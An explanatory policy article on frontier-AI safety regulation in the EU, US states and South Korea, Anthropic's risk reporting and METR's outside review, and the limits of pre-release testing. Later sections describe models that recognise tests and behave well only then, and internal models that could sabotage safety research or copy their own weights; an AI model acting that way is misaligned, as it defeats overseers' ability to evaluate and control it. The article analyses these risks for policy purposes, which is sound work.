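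Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This keeps the Article 55 duties from applying to ordinary customers. But removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute, so the test is a poor measure of how much risk a change adds.

For serious incidents, the Code sets these deadlines for a first report:

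| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The legal basis for requiring companies to report a stolen model is weak. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI *system* causes, and a stolen model may not have harmed anyone yet. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Commission's guidelines and the Code both include cybersecurity breaches, but neither text is binding. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it has nothing to report until someone uses the stolen copy to cause harm.

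### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies, according to a guide for AI company staff from METR (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The Commission's powers to enforce Article 55 began on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

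Four months is too short to judge these powers by their results. Early results may also be hard to see, because the Office must keep providers' trade secrets and other information confidential. It could persuade a company to delay a model, or accept a poor report, without the public knowing.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The term covers certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

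These developers must publish a report before or when they deploy a new model or a *substantially modified* version of an existing one. Each must describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore define the term narrowly and update a model many times without publishing a new report, although outsiders can read its definition.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule (Morrison Foerster, 2025). These summaries aren't public, but from 2027 the office must publish yearly anonymised reports on safety incidents.

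The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. According to METR, New York still requires a more detailed framework than California does, and companies must report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

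South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Besides rules for high-impact uses, it has an article on models above a compute threshold, and AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* groups this article with the EU and Californian rules. A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Developers of these models must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life cycle, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

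| | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, with further conditions |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, in more detail | No |
| Report on a new model | Public, by deployment | Public, by deployment | To the ministry; the Act sets no link to release |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | No deadline in the Act |
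| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026; grace period of at least a year for fines |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the highest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine in California would be 0.002% of its revenue, and the Korean fine would be smaller still. The American laws therefore depend mostly on publicity and on the lawsuits that might follow if a developer breaks its commitments. California can fine a developer for not following the framework it wrote, which makes the commitments more credible but also gives cautious developers a reason to commit to less.

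None of the three laws requires outside testing. Illinois came closer in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law rather than testing the model, so a company that carefully follows a lax framework could pass.

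### Can Washington override the states?

The US federal government has opposed state rules for the most capable models, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law.

SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act are probably harder to challenge than Colorado's 2024 law, because they mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans, without dictating what their models produce. They also have some industry support. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three laws, which have nearly identical definitions, as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws a national standard in practice, since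 developers will use the same models in every state.

A federal law could still replace all three with stronger or weaker rules, and companies that find a single standard convenient have a reason to support either kind.

### One company's risk report and its outside review

Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes reports on the risks of its own models. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and the company had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

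One section covers the risk that AI will automate research, including research on AI itself, which could create new dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this risk. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

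In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But they thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already. METR had read a private version of the report, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares its wording with the public one:

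| Source | How much AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | Best estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to the threshold of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A safety margin like the one in the EU Code would have made the argument over 1.97 unnecessary, because even a 10% margin would count anything above 1.8 as crossing the threshold.

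### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR had access from 12 August to 29 October for its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves, so it had to rely on Anthropic's own measurements.

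Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is weak evidence about the company's progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

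Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where a redaction mattered. But outsiders can check only the benchmark analysis and have to trust METR on the rest. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

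The company has a serious reason for the redactions. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing its methods could speed it up further. But a company that wanted to hide bad news could give the same reason, and readers couldn't tell the difference. A regulator could see the evidence in confidence. The EU's AI Office already receives largely unredacted model reports, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should demand the full METR report.

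Outside review has found faults that readers would otherwise have had little reason to suspect. METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February report was "inadequate" to establish the report's conclusion, although other evidence led METR to the same conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

But the company decides how much access a reviewer gets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Still, a company that expected a worse review could have vetoed it or not invited METR.

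Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### What a test before release can miss

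Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests. Its developer would need about 30,000 independent tests, by the rule of three, to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. After release, if the model received 10 million requests a day, the behavior would occur about 1,000 times daily.

Running more tests is often easier than running longer ones, because developers can run many short tests at once. But some harms may appear only after an AI agent has worked for weeks, or when thousands of people share ways to get around a safeguard. Neither Article 55 nor the state laws set a minimum test period, and a developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to keep testing short.

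More tests don't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would then see misbehaviour only 0.2% of the time. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the real rate.

According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to study 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This makes good behaviour in an alignment test weaker evidence than it used to be, although a model that can tell the two kinds apart may not be able to tell a test from real work, and a model that recognises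 a test may not behave any differently. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use. They can also monitor the model after release. Monitoring doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, but it finds some harms only after they have happened.

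A report due at release can also come too late. A company may use a new model for months to write its software and run its experiments before any customer sees it, and Model 2 might never have had a release date. Such a model could sabotage the company's safety research or copy its own weights elsewhere before the report was due. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of this kind of risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily.

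The law only partly covers internal use. California requires summaries of any assessments, but no test before a company uses a model internally. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act includes risks from development, and the Code's lighter tests during training should catch some of them. It is less clear what the EU can do about a model that never goes on the market. The Act's preamble excludes some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. Anthropic has its own review before internal deployment, which it could change or drop at any time.

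### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for the leading developers and put evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

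The proposals address several of the weaknesses above. Evaluators who work inside a company could see how it uses a model before release, and a legal right of access would stop the company from setting the terms on which they work. The 60-day waiting period would give them time to test a model before it influenced its successor. But it may be too short to find a harm that develops slowly, and it wouldn't solve the problem of models that recognise tests.

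David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a power to block training would be valuable to any company that could influence how officials used it.

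The objection is weaker against mandatory outside testing alone. The state laws already exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, and a federal law could do the same. The rules would also bind Anthropic, which could no longer decide what an evaluator sees. If the proposals did protect the largest developers, lawmakers could reduce that advantage by having a public body choose the evaluators and charging each developer in proportion to its revenue.
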